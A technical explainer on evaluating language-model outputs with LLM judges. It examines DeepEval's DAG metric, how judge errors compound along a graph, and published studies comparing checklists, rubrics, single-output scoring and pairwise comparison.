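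Here are three invented summaries of the meeting. The first has the right headings in the right order, but gives Wednesday as the deadline for the fixes. The second is accurate but puts the conclusion before the body. The third is also accurate, but its last heading is "Next steps" instead of "Conclusion".

| Summary | Extracted headings | All three present? | In order? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
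| First (wrong deadline) | Intro, Body, Conclusion | Yes | Yes | 10, so 1.0 |
| Second (wrong order) | Intro, Conclusion, Body | Yes | Two are out of order | 4, so 0.4 |
| Third (missing heading) | Intro, Body, Next steps | No | Not asked | 0 |

The only summary that passes is the one with a false deadline. The graph worked as intended, since DeepEval calls this metric "Format Correctness" and none of the graph's questions concerns the content. But a team that saw only a score of 1.0 could easily assume the summary was good.

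The scores of 0, 2 and 4 are all below the default threshold, so the differences between them don't affect which summaries pass. They matter only if the developer averages the scores or uses them to see what went wrong.

### Replacing the top score with G-Eval

To check the content as well, the developer can replace the score of 10 in step 3 with a G-Eval call. Its criterion might be that the summary agrees with the transcript and includes every decision and deadline, so its prompt would need both texts. Suppose G-Eval would give the first summary 0.3 and the other two 0.9.

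| Summary | Last step | Score with a fixed 10 | Score with G-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (wrong deadline) | G-Eval | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Second (wrong order) | Order of the headings | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Third (missing heading) | Presence of the headings | 0 | 0 |

The first summary now fails, as it should. The other two keep their scores, because neither reaches G-Eval. Skipping G-Eval saves calls, since the third summary needs only two, but it also means the 0.4 and the 0.3 measure different things. If the second summary also had the wrong deadline, it would have both faults and still score 0.4, ranking above the first.

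The developer can't fix this within DeepEval's graph by deducting points from the G-Eval score when the order is wrong. The final score comes from whichever answer or metric ends the route, and no node adds or averages scores. The developer would have to run G-Eval separately and deduct the points in code.

CheckLLM's *DAG Metric* calculates the score differently. Every node gives a score from 0 to 1, and the next step depends on whether that score reaches a threshold or which range it falls in. The final score is a weighted average of the scores on the route, unless the route reaches a node the developer has marked as final, in which case only that node's score counts. If a safety check gives 0.9 and a quality check gives 0.5, the result is 0.7 with equal weights, or 0.5 if the quality check is final. Scores from two DAG tools are therefore not comparable, even when the questions are the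 same.

Until a fix in November 2026, DeepEval also dropped some settings without warning from a G-Eval at the end of a graph. These included the rubric and strict mode, so the judge scored without the rules the developer had written. Checking which version produced older results shows whether they could be affected.

### Is the result deterministic?

A procedure is deterministic if the same input always gives the same result. Ip called the DAG metric "fully deterministic" in 2025, and *The LLM Evaluation Framework*, the description that comes with the DeepEval software, still calls it "deterministic". But DeepEval acknowledges in its documentation that the judge's answers can vary.

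The questions, routes and scores are fixed, so the judge can't give a 7 to a summary with its headings in the wrong order, and the same answers lead to the same score. This is an advantage over a single prompt, in which the judge could weigh a missing heading differently each time. If the route ends in G-Eval, however, the final score can vary even when the answers are the same.

The third summary shows how much the score can still change between runs. Its last section has the content of a conclusion under the heading "Next steps". The question requires a heading called "conclusion", so the answer should be no, but a lenient judge might answer yes. Suppose it answers no in 80% of runs, and in the other 20% answers yes and then finds the order correct. In the original graph, the summary would score 0 in the first case and 1.0 in the second. A judge that graded the whole summary in one call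 might be just as uncertain, but its score could change by as little as from 4 to 5.

Asking the question three times and taking the majority answer would add two calls and raise the share of runs that score 0 from 80% to about 90%. Rewording the question to specify whether other headings count would probably help more.

Adding steps to a DAG makes its result more consistent only if the small questions are much easier to answer consistently than the large one. This is probably true of listing headings but may not be true of judging whether a reply is "helpful". Every added call is another chance for the result to change. In the rubric experiment described earlier, a judge repeated 87% of its own verdicts. If each of three answers repeated at that rate independently, all three would match in only about two-thirds of reruns. Confident AI's *Deep Acyclic Graph*, an early version of the documentation,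 claims that "the more processing you do, the more deterministic your evaluation gets", which isn't true in general.

Developers often set the temperature to zero to reduce the variation. But some reasoning models reject any temperature setting, and in November 2026 DeepEval stopped sending a default temperature through LiteLLM, one of its connections to model providers.

### How errors accumulate along a route

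A steady answer can still be wrong. Suppose a summary needs three answers in a row, each is right 95% of the time, and the errors are independent. The chance that all three are right is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.857, or about 86%. The chance falls quickly on longer routes:

| Each answer right | Three answers | Five answers | Ten answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 73% | 59% | 35% |
| 95% | 86% | 77% | 60% |
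| 98% | 94% | 90% | 82% |
| 99% | 97% | 95% | 90% |

For all three answers to be right 95% of the time, each one would have to be right about 98.3% of the time.

An accuracy of 95% is a reasonable guess for a strong judge. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash judged whether claims were supported, and it agreed with one human annotator on 90.2% of 102 claims and with another on 95.0% of 101. Both samples were balanced between claims Gemini had called supported and unsupported, so a judge that always gave the same answer would not have reached these figures. At these rates, three answers in a row would all be right 73% to 86% of the time. The human labels were also imperfect, since the two annotators agreed on only 87.8% of the 49 claims they both labelled.

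The same study shows that judges still differ in strictness when they answer yes/no questions. GPT-5.2 flagged 12 claims that the first annotator had accepted as supported, apparently because it was stricter about overstatement. In a graph, a stricter judge would send more outputs down the failing branch.

The errors in a real graph are rarely independent, but this hardly affects the worst case. If each of the three answers is right 95% of the time overall, all three are right at least 85% of the time. The figure is 85% if no two errors ever occur on the same output, and it rises to 95% if the errors always occur on the same outputs. Some overlap is likely, because a confusing summary can cause errors at every step.

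An error in a task node is especially likely to affect later steps. In the meeting graph, steps 2 and 3 use the list of headings, not the summary itself. If step 1 misses the heading "Conclusion", step 2 will correctly report that it isn't on the list, and a good summary will score 0. The guide's example for whole conversations is riskier because its first step summarises the conversation and later questions rely on that summary. If the summary leaves out a rude remark, the judge can't detect the rudeness later. DeepEval lets developers avoid this by also giving the later nodes the original text.

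When an output must pass every question in the graph, the judge's errors mostly block good outputs. Suppose the shoe shop's chatbot replies must pass three yes/no checks, and the judge gets each one right 95% of the time, independently of the others. A reply that follows every rule passes only if the judge gets all three checks right, so the graph wrongly rejects it 14% of the time. A reply that breaks one rule passes only if the judge misses that violation and gets the other two checks right, which happens 4.5% of the time. If 50 of 1,000 replies break one rule each and the rest break none, the graph blocks about 48 of the 50 bad replies and about 135 of the 950 good ones. Roughly three out of four blocked replies are therefore good.

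A single call wouldn't necessarily do better, because a judge that applies all three rules at once has a harder task and may be right less than 86% of the time. The next section covers experiments on whether splitting the task makes the overall judgement more accurate.

### Mistakes in the design

DeepEval can check that a graph is complete, but not that it makes sense. It would accept a policy check that gave 10 for a violation and 0 for compliance, or a question that the judge lacks the evidence to answer. One graph in DeepEval's guide has the second problem. It first checks a support reply for false refund promises and then classifies the reply's quality, with "Helpful and clear" as the best answer. The sample code gives the second node only the reply, so the judge can't tell whether it helps with what the customer asked.

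The wording of the named answers can also cause errors. In the support graph, the answers are "Helpful and clear", "Helpful but unclear" and "Dismissive", which score 10, 6 and 2. A polite, clear reply that doesn't solve the problem fits none of them, but the judge still has to choose one. An extra answer such as "Polite but unhelpful" would cover this case.

The meeting graph has a similar flaw. Suppose the headings are reversed, with "Conclusion" first and "Intro" last. "Body" is still in the middle, so only two headings are in the wrong position. "Two are out of order" therefore fits, giving a score of 4. But every pair of headings is in the wrong order, so "All out of order" also fits, giving a score of 2. Both scores fail at the default threshold, so the ambiguity does little harm here. If the scores were 6 and 2, whether the summary passed would depend on which answer the judge chose.

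A graph also doesn't check any rule the developer left out. Under the original meeting graph, a summary with three correct headings and nothing beneath them would score 1.0. A summary with a second "Body" section might also score 1.0, since no question covers duplicates. A judge that assessed the whole summary in one call would probably detect an empty section even if the prompt didn't mention it.

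### Jumps in the score at a branch

A small difference in how the judge interprets an output can change the score a lot. The guide's conversation example tests whether a chatbot stays playful while satisfying the user's requests. If the user is satisfied, the judge classifies the chatbot's behaviour as "Rude", "Neutral" or "Playful", for a score of 0, 5 or 10. In the sample conversation, the user asks whether to take an umbrella, and the chatbot replies, "You trying to be stylish? I don't recommend it." The guide notes that this reply could be rude but could just as well be playful, so the score could be 0 or 1.0 depending on how the judge classifies it.

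Jumps are useful when the rule is strict. If a reply promises a refund the shop won't pay, the shop probably wants the reply to fail however small the error. For qualities that vary by degree, such as tone, the developer can add answers between the extremes or end the route with G-Eval.

In conversations, some of the uncertainty comes from judging too much text at once. DeepEval's *Conversational DAG* lets the developer limit a node to a range of turns, such as the greeting or the last few messages. This helps when a rule applies to only one part of the conversation, but it wouldn't settle whether the umbrella reply was rude.

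### Checks that ordinary code does better

A few lines of code could find the three headings in a meeting summary and compare their positions. The code would return the same result every time and use almost no compute. It would replace all three model calls in the original graph, so only the G-Eval step would still need a model.

DeepEval's examples often use a judge for checks like this. One of Ip's sample graphs first checks whether the output has at most four sentences, and sends only outputs that pass to a G-Eval for helpfulness. Ip also suggests using a graph to reject invalid JSON, which a standard parser can do exactly. Moving a bullet-point count from G-Eval to a graph doesn't help much, because a language model still does the counting.

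A model is the better choice when the format varies. If some summaries contain the heading "Introduction" and others mark their headings only in bold, a simple program will miss some headings. The developer could use a model to extract the headings in a standard form, and code to check whether they are all present and in order.

DeepEval's graph has no node type for ordinary code. DeepEval does offer metrics that need no model, including one for exact matches and one for text patterns, both added in November 2025 according to its changelog for that year, *2025* (2025). But a metric can only end a route in the graph, so it can't determine whether another step runs. To screen outputs with code, the developer has to run the code first and start the graph only for outputs that pass.

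### Letting a classifier answer the questions

In September 2026, DeepEval added an experimental option to have Jev, a classifier from TypeSafe AI, answer the questions. Jev returns a probability for each possible answer instead of writing text, so a language model still carries out the task nodes, which require writing. If a call to Jev fails, the language model answers the question, so different judges may decide the same question in different runs.

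DeepEval describes Jev's probabilities as calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the answers it gives a 70% probability should be right. This is a vendor's claim, and the DAG metric's documentation gives no accuracy figures to support it.

Even if the claim is true, the graph makes little use of it. On a yes/no question, a probability of at least 0.5 counts as a yes, so 0.51 and 0.99 lead to the same branch, while 0.49 leads to the other. If Jev gave a probability of 0.2 that the third meeting summary has all its headings, the summary would score 0. The software could instead weight the two outcomes by their probabilities, as G-Eval does with ratings, so that the score would not jump when the probability reaches 0.5. In the original graph, if the order was certain to be correct, the summary would then score 0.2 × 1.0 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2.

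The cut-off of 0.5 also treats both kinds of error as equally bad. A shop that mainly wants to stop false promises might prefer to block any reply with at least a 20% chance of containing one. No documented setting changes the cut-off.

### Tests against human ratings

No published study appears to have tested DeepEval's DAG metric against human ratings. Ip also gives no figures to support the claim that graphs work equally well with weaker judge models.

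The closest evidence is from *AgentEval* (2026), which uses a different kind of graph. It evaluates agents, which are systems that complete a task in several steps, often using software tools. The nodes of its graph are the agent's steps, and the arrows show which steps depend on which, so that the judge can trace an error back to its source. In a DeepEval graph, the nodes are the judge's questions.

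The researchers tested four judge models. In the table, agreement with human raters is a chance-corrected kappa.

| Judge | Agreement with humans (κ) | Failures detected | False alarms | Root cause identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.84 | 89% | 7% | 72% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.81 | 87% | 9% | 69% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.77 | 83% | 11% | 65% |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.73 | 80% | 13% | 61% |

With every judge, using the graph worked significantly better than scoring the steps without it. This suggests that information about how the steps depend on one another helps a judge. It doesn't show that scores from a developer's own graph of questions would agree better with human judgments than scores from a single prompt.

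The results also give some reason to doubt that weaker models judge as well as stronger ones when a graph divides up the work. GPT-4o-mini and Llama agreed less with the human raters than GPT-4o did, missed more failures and raised more false alarms. All four models are now old, so the gap between a strong and a cheap judge may be different today.

The advantage also depended on how well a graph fitted the task. When the researchers randomly added loops or other structures that don't fit a DAG to half of the agents' records, the share of failures detected fell to 78%. When about 60% of the records had such structures, the graph's lead over the simpler method shrank to less than five percentage points.

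## Does splitting a judgement into small checks make it more accurate?

The case for a DAG rests on the idea that a judge answers several narrow questions better than one broad one. Vongthongsri claims that a finer breakdown reduces ambiguity and the risk that the score differs from what the developer wanted. This is a vendor's claim without data, but researchers make similar arguments. Combining many qualities into one overall score takes a strong judge, as Malaquias et al. (2026) point out in *Prosa*, while a narrow verdict concerns only one criterion. Researchers have tested this idea on several methods similar to the DAG, but not on DeepEval's graphs.

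### A checklist for one quality

*CheckEval* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) replaces a rating from 1 to 5 with a list of yes/no questions. People first divide a quality into parts and write three to five questions. Fluency, for example, is divided into formatting, grammar, completeness and readability. GPT-4o then adds variants and more detailed questions, such as whether proper nouns are spelled correctly, and removes irrelevant or repetitive ones. For news summaries, the final lists have 23 to 35 questions per quality. The score is the share of "yes" answers, so 15 out of 20 gives 0.75.

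Twelve judges scored the same summaries and dialogue replies with G-Eval and with CheckEval. The table gives the average Spearman correlation with human ratings for five of them:

| Judge | Summaries, G-Eval | Summaries, CheckEval | Dialogue, G-Eval | Dialogue, CheckEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4o | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
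| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Mistral Small | 0.18 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| Average of all 12 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.55 |

The checklist helped all 12 judges on summaries and 10 of them on dialogue. On summaries, the gain was large for judges that had done badly with G-Eval and very small for the two that had done best with it.

The judges also agreed more with one another. Lee and colleagues report that Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure of agreement among several raters, rose from 0.09 with G-Eval to 0.48 with CheckEval on summaries. These figures probably exaggerate the gap. Alpha should nearly match Fleiss' kappa, a similar measure, for complete two-valued ratings, but when they reduced G-Eval's ratings to two values, alpha was 0.11 and kappa was 0.28. By kappa, agreement rose from 0.28 to 0.48 on summaries and from about 0.39 to 0.45 on dialogue.

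Agreement between judges is also limited evidence of accuracy, because judges can agree on an answer that people would reject. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) split rubrics into 75 small criteria and reworded those on which five judges disagreed. Agreement between the judges then rose, but their agreement with people did not.

### Did the splitting cause the gain?

CheckEval differs from G-Eval in how finely it scores as well as in the number of questions. Lee and colleagues ran G-Eval at temperature zero with one rating per text, so it returned whole numbers without the averaging described earlier. A list of 25 questions has 26 possible scores and produces fewer ties. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, breaking ties accounted for nearly all the gain from averaging. Lee and colleagues also tried averaging three G-Eval ratings, which made no difference, but they tested this only with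 Mistral Large on dialogue, where the two methods were already almost level.

The questions also spell out what people mean by "fluency", which a short definition doesn't. Without the questions GPT-4o added, the average correlation on summaries fell only from 0.48 to 0.46, so most of the gain came from the three to five questions that people wrote. A single prompt that listed the same points and asked for one score might have raised the correlation just as much, but Lee and colleagues didn't test that.

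*Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026) gives a closer comparison, with judges applying essay rubrics either whole or in parts. On one essay task, the whole rubric reached a Kendall's tau of 0.437 with human scores, and four of the five parts did slightly better, at 0.439 to 0.464. On two other tasks, only one part in four beat the whole rubric. The first task's rubric combined several decisions, while the other two tasks had simpler rubrics. The differences are small, but the pattern makes sense because splitting an already simple question removes little difficulty.

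TICK (Cook and colleagues, 2024) has a model write a new checklist for each request instead of one for each quality. If a user asks for a 250-word recommendation letter, one question might be whether the letter has about 250 words. *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues, 2025) tested TICK's prompts, without its worked examples, and five other ways of generating checklists. GPT-4o wrote the questions. Eight judges answered them and then gave an overall verdict themselves, rather than having it calculated from their answers.

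Checklists helped when the judges compared two answers. On 885 pairs, six of the eight judges were least accurate without a checklist. The results were mixed when the judges scored 250 single answers from 1 to 5. Compared with using no checklist, each judge did better with at least one checklist setting and worse with at least one other. No way of writing the checklist questions was consistently best.

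Furuhashi and colleagues also tried using a checklist only where a judge had given inconsistent verdicts across ten repeats. This brought a significant improvement in 20 of 48 combinations of judge and checklist type in pairwise comparison, and in none of the 48 in single-output scoring. DAG-based evaluation scores single outputs, so the single-output result is the relevant one.

Flaws in the human scores may explain some of the disagreement. About 40% of the questions in the unhelpful checklists moved the judge's score away from the human one, but more than 85% of such questions looked usable on inspection. Many of them matched questions that people had written for the same task.

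### Questions that experts write for each case

Physicians write the questions for HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical answers. Each criterion is a specific expectation worth a positive or negative number of points, and the score is the points earned as a share of the points available (*OpenAIs HealthBench in Action*, 2025). *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) applied HealthBench's rubrics to Google's AI-written search summaries, with a median of 12 criteria per summary. About 30% of the criteria described content that a good answer should avoid. GPT-4.1 judged each criterion in a separate request.

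Researchers usually report a judge's accuracy on such criteria as macro-F1. F1 combines the share of cases labelled "met" that really are met with the share of met cases that the judge finds. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for "met" and "not met", so a judge can't do well by always giving the more common answer. Random answers score about 0.5 and perfect answers score 1. HealthBench's developers reported 0.709 for GPT-4.1 against physicians, and *Does the Citation Matter?* got 0.707 when it repeated the test on a sample. In *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, GPT-5.1 scored 0.779 against one group of physicians and 0.738 against another. There is therefore a lot of disagreement even on narrow medical questions, though some of it is between physicians.

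*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) uses much more detailed rubrics. It tests AI agents on reproducing the results of 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. Each paper's rubric is a tree that divides the whole task into smaller and smaller parts, ending in "leaves", each a single requirement that an expert could check in under 15 minutes. The 20 trees have 8,316 leaves in total. The judge marks each leaf 0 or 1, and software calculates the score of each higher node as the weighted average of the nodes directly below it. For example, a leaf that carries half the weight of its branch, on a branch that carries a fifth of the total, is worth 10% of the final score.

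OpenAI's o3-mini reached an F1 of 0.83 on hand-graded attempts and cost $66 per attempt. The larger o1 reached 0.84 but cost $830, while GPT-4o-mini cost $8 and reached only 0.59, not far above the 0.49 of random answers. This is further evidence against Ip's claim that weaker judges do equally well once a developer has divided up the task. The models are old, but the researchers had already made the questions about as narrow as they could.

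Grading an attempt by hand takes tens of hours, so the judge saves a lot of work, but people still have to write the rubrics. Each rubric took several weeks and the help of one of the paper's original authors, and Starace and colleagues found it hard to train others to write rubrics well.

These tests show that a good judge can answer narrow questions fairly accurately. They don't show that the total of those answers is better than a single overall score, because neither HealthBench's grader test nor PaperBench's compared the two. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) also lacks this comparison. It found that replacing one human rater with a model did not lower the group's agreement on 91 of 103 criteria for student answers, but the overall scores from both people and models were sums of their scores on the criteria.

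*RubricsTree* (2026) compares overall scoring with small checks for judging personal health assistants. The judge's agreement with six experts, measured by intraclass correlation, was 0.291 when it gave overall scores based on general principles and 0.876 when it used a tree of yes/no checks. This is the largest gain of any study here, but the developers were testing their own method. The checks presumably also contained medical detail that the principles lacked, so the gain can't all be credited to splitting.

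### Errors that no question covers

A rubric can only penalise what its writers thought of. *When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) took medical answers from OpenAI's o3, had another model insert one error into each, and scored both versions with the same rubric. In one example, the error was a hundredfold overdose, yet the two versions scored practically the same.

The most common result was a tie. Counting ties as half a win, the original beat the damaged copy in 59.9% of the HealthBench pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. On HealthBench Professional, which has about two criteria per question instead of eleven, the result was close to chance. Clinicians checked a sample of the errors and judged in 80% of their reviews that the error could change the diagnosis or treatment. Wrong doses were among the errors that clinicians agreed on most, but the rubrics rarely detected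 them compared with other errors.

Criteria written for the specific question separated the two versions better than general ones did (61% against 54%), but they helped only if they mentioned the fact altered by the error. In a separate test with known wrong answers, when Farrow and colleagues removed the fact-checking criteria from detailed rubrics, the share of ties on the hardest cases rose from 3.6% to 39%. The benefit of a detailed rubric therefore seems to come mainly from the facts it gives the judge, and a single prompt could include those facts too.

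Question-answer generation (QAG) bases its questions on the output being judged instead of using a fixed list. Ip describes it as breaking a broad judgement into closed questions and computing a score from the answers, and DeepEval uses it in many built-in metrics. For example, to check a reply against source documents, a model can extract each factual statement from the reply and judge whether the documents support it. The score is the share of statements that are supported. Ip gives no accuracy figures for these metrics.

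Farrow and colleagues tested a similar method, which searches the web for evidence on each statement, on 380 pairs that the rubrics had scored as ties. It extracted the inserted error as a statement in 88.7% of cases and flagged 87.5% of those as unsupported, so it caught about 78% of the inserted errors. But it also flagged at least one statement in 55.3% of the original answers. Nobody checked whether those flagged statements were real errors or false alarms, so the method's precision is unknown.

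The method also can't detect omissions, and Farrow and colleagues excluded them from this test. A judge given the shoe shop's returns policy would probably find every statement in Reply A supported and give it full marks, even though the reply leaves out the condition that the shoes be unworn.

### Qualities that belong to the whole text

In Lee and colleagues' detailed results, CheckEval raised the correlation for coherence for all 12 judges but lowered it for relevance, meaning whether a summary selects the important content, for nine of them. With GPT-4 Turbo, the correlation for relevance dropped from 0.51 to 0.42. The gain for coherence is surprising, because one would expect splitting to fail when each sentence can be fine while the text as a whole is incoherent. Perhaps many faults of coherence are visible at a particular place in the text, whereas relevance depends on how a summary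 balances its points, which a count of "yes" answers captures poorly.

Yes/no answers also lose information when quality varies within a text. Lee and colleagues give the example of a long answer that begins well and ends badly, where neither "yes" nor "no" correctly answers "Is it clear?" Their checklist also gave poor dialogue replies almost uniformly low scores for their use of the facts, while G-Eval was better at distinguishing bad replies from very bad ones.

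### Overlap and weights

If three of ten questions all concern spelling, one misspelled name could take away 30% of the score. In practice, a little overlap does no harm. Lee and colleagues had people remove the one or two repetitive questions per quality that GPT-4o had missed, and the correlations hardly changed. Overlap could do more harm in a longer or less carefully filtered list.

Equal weights cause a bigger problem when one fault matters more than the rest. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, two people are discussing a concert so bad that audience members sued the band, and the chatbot replies that it thinks the concert "was really cool". The judge answered "yes" to seven of the eight questions about naturalness, for a score of 0.88, and "no" only to whether the reply related to the topic. Human raters also found the reply natural, so the score is defensible. But if the criterion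 had been whether the reply makes sense, that one fault should have lowered the score by far more than an eighth.

Learning the weights from data did not help much either. When Lee and colleagues fitted them to the human ratings of a fifth of the summaries, the correlation rose for only two of the 12 judges. Equal weights are therefore a reasonable default for ranking summaries. They make less sense for the shoe shop, where a false refund promise costs money and should count for more than a stiff greeting.

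When experts set the weights, their reasons are often unclear. *GAPS* (2025), a rival medical benchmark, criticises HealthBench because its writers give no transparent rationale for ranking one point above another. PaperBench at least states its rule, which is to weight each result by its importance to the paper rather than by how hard it is to reproduce.

### From a checklist to a graph

In a checklist or a PaperBench tree, the judge answers every question and software adds up the answers. In a DAG, an answer can determine which questions come next, and the last step alone sets the score, so one wrong answer can change the score much more. Suppose a judge answers each of 20 questions correctly 95% of the time, independently, and the output is flawless. With a checklist, the output scores 0.95 on average and falls below 0.85 less than 2% of the time. If one of the questions is a gate, meaning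 that failing it sets the score to 0, the output scores 0 in 5% of cases. However, a reply whose only fault is a false refund promise would still score about 0.9 on average on the checklist, while a gate for that fault would give it 0 whenever the judge detected the promise.

A judge that errs mostly in one direction does more damage in a graph than in a checklist. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), three judges checked research plans against rubrics. They confirmed 89% to 98% of the violations that experts had found, but accepted only 22% to 49% of the items that experts considered satisfied. In a checklist, this strictness lowers all the scores and may leave the ranking roughly intact. Used as a gate in a graph, even the most lenient of these judges would reject about half of the good plans, and three such gates in a row would pass only about 12% of them if the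 errors were independent.

The higher correlations in CheckEval therefore don't apply to a DAG, because they are for scores averaged over many answers. None of these studies ran the same questions as both a checklist and a graph. The accuracy of the individual answers is still relevant to a DAG, and it suggests that a developer should expect a noticeable error rate at each node, even with a strong judge, and should put the relevant facts into the question.

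Some evidence also supports using yes/no nodes rather than nodes with several named answers. In *ResearchRubrics* (2025), a benchmark of long research reports, three judges reached a macro-F1 of 0.72 to 0.76 on yes/no criteria, but only 0.53 to 0.57 when they could also give partial credit. Part of the drop occurs because random answers score lower with three options than with two. The rest probably reflects disagreement about what counts as partial.

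If a graph ends in G-Eval, the final judgement is as broad as it was before the split, so splitting can only make the earlier checks more accurate.

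## Does single-output scoring or pairwise comparison find the better output more often?

Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 and 58 human experts, mostly graduate students, judge answers to the MT-Bench questions. GPT-4 agreed with the humans 85% of the time, and the humans agreed with one another 81% of the time. These figures exclude every case in which either side declared a tie, and every comparison in which GPT-4 changed its verdict after the answers swapped places. People who recommend LLM judges often repeat the figures. Confident AI's *LLM-as-a-Judge Metrics*, for example, credits judges with a "higher alignment rate than humans (81%)".

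The table gives both versions for the first question of each conversation. To get preferences from single scores, Zheng and colleagues counted the higher-scoring answer as the winner.

| Who is compared | Agreement, ties counted | Agreement, ties left out | Votes that remain without ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 comparing pairs, and a person | 66% | 85% | 859 of 1,343 |
| GPT-4 scoring single answers, and a person | 60% | 85% | 739 of 1,280 |
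| Two people | 63% | 81% | 479 of 721 |

With ties counted, GPT-4's pairwise comparisons are three points above the human figure, and its single-output scores are three points below it. The lead for pairwise comparisons could be due to chance with this many votes.

Even the 85% doesn't show that GPT-4 judges better than a person, because a judge can exceed the rate at which people agree with each other just by picking the answer most people prefer. Suppose nine out of ten people prefer the same answer in every pair. A judge that always picks that answer will agree with a randomly chosen person 90% of the time, while two randomly chosen people will agree only 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time.

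For a developer choosing between the two formats, the gap between 66% and 60% agreement matters more, and nearly all of it comes from ties. When GPT-4 and the person both picked a winner, they agreed 85% of the time in either format. But GPT-4 called more ties when it scored the answers, so both picked a winner in only 58% of cases, against 64% when it compared them. Pairwise comparison led by a similar margin on the second question of each conversation (66% against 59%) and on votes from Chatbot Arena (64% against 60%).

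Leaving out ties also makes weak judges look better. On the Chatbot Arena votes, Claude-v1 agreed with people 84% of the time without ties, almost as often as GPT-4 (87%). With ties counted, Claude-v1 agreed 53% of the time and GPT-4 64%. Claude-v1 contradicted itself or declared a tie so often that its 84% figure covers fewer than half of the votes.

### When single scores tie

Many researchers prefer pairwise comparison. *Who can we trust?* (2026) summarizes the common view that comparisons tend to be more stable than absolute scores and closer to human judgement. The strongest recent evidence for this comes from *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), in which GPT-5 judged the same 7,000 pairs of answers in both formats. In one format it scored each answer from 0 to 100, and in the other it saw both answers and chose one or declared a tie. The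 prompts came from Chatbot Arena, and most of the answers came from similar Llama models.

| Format | Ties | Right when it picked a winner | Right overall, a tie counting as half | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single scores | 59.8% | 75.2% | 60.5% | 21.1% |
| Comparison | 3.9% | 81.1% | 80.6% | 61.2% |

The last column shows how much the judge's choices improve on random ones, from 0% for random choice to 100% for always choosing the better answer. The rise from 21.1% to 61.2% is the same result as the rise in accuracy, on a scale that makes it look larger. With two answers, random choice is right half the time, so 80.6% accuracy is about 61% of the way from 50% to 100%.

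On 3,662 pairs, GPT-5 gave both answers the same single-output score although the reference labels favoured one. It used only about 20 of the 101 possible scores, so many answers of different quality got the same number. When it compared the tied answers directly, it almost always chose one, and it was right 78.5% of the time. These pairs account for roughly 15 of the 20 points by which pairwise comparison raised overall accuracy.

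Scoring each answer repeatedly also breaks ties, but it helped less. On a sample of 500 prompts, Landesberg scored each answer five times and averaged the results. The share of prompts with a tie for first place fell from 99% to 29%, but accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%. Presumably, noise in the scores broke some of the ties.

The 7,000 pairs include 500 easy ones, in which one answer was deliberately bad, and these raise the accuracy of both formats. The reference labels are scores that came with the dataset, and Landesberg doesn't describe them as human votes. The table therefore shows how well GPT-5 matched those scores, which may differ from people's preferences.

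### A high correlation can hide poor choices

Landesberg's study also shows why a good correlation with reference scores is weak evidence that a judge can pick the better of two answers. GPT-5's single scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores across all prompts and answers, but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt.

Suppose the shoe shop's chatbot answers an easy question about opening hours twice and a hard question about customs duties twice. People score the answers to the easy question 9 and 8 out of 10, and the answers to the hard question 4 and 3. The judge gives 8 and 8 for the easy question and 4 and 4 for the hard one. Across the four answers, the correlation between the judge's scores and people's scores is 0.98. But the judge's scores differ only between questions, so the shop would have to choose at random between two answers to the same question.

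Landesberg calculates the within-prompt correlation by subtracting each prompt's average score from the scores of its answers, separately for the judge and the reference, and then correlating the differences. In the shop's case, the judge's scores would all become zero. In Landesberg's data, 74% of the variation in GPT-5's scores and 81% of the variation in the reference scores was between prompts, so most of the agreement was about which prompts had good answers.

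Including the deliberately bad answers, which are easy to judge, raised the overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82, although GPT-5 was no better at separating the similar answers.

The gap between the two correlations also appeared with newer and older judges, on 500 shared prompts where the judge had to pick the best of four answers from its single scores:

| Judge | Correlation over everything | Correlation within prompts | Share of the possible gain |
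|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

GPT-5.2's single scores were good enough to capture most of the gain. Changing the judge can therefore matter as much as changing the format.

Rescaling a judge's scores to match the reference on average doesn't help find the better answer if the scores keep their order, because the same answer still comes first and the ties remain.

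### Choosing among four answers

The advantage of comparison is less certain with more than two answers. Landesberg reused the comparisons from the 7,000 pairs to choose among four answers to each of 3,741 prompts. Comparison achieved 51.3% of the possible gain, up from 20.7% with single scores, and picked the best answer 40.8% of the time instead of 31.8%. But almost no prompt had comparisons for all six pairs of answers, and Landesberg calls the result exploratory.

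A stricter test gave the opposite result, with single-output scoring ahead of pairwise comparison. For each prompt, the judge either scored four answers one at a time or compared all six pairs of them. On 100 prompts, GPT-4.1 mini captured 26.2% of the possible gain with single scores and 12.3% with comparisons. On 40 prompts, GPT-5 captured 79.8% and 68.6%. The comparisons also used more than twice as many tokens.

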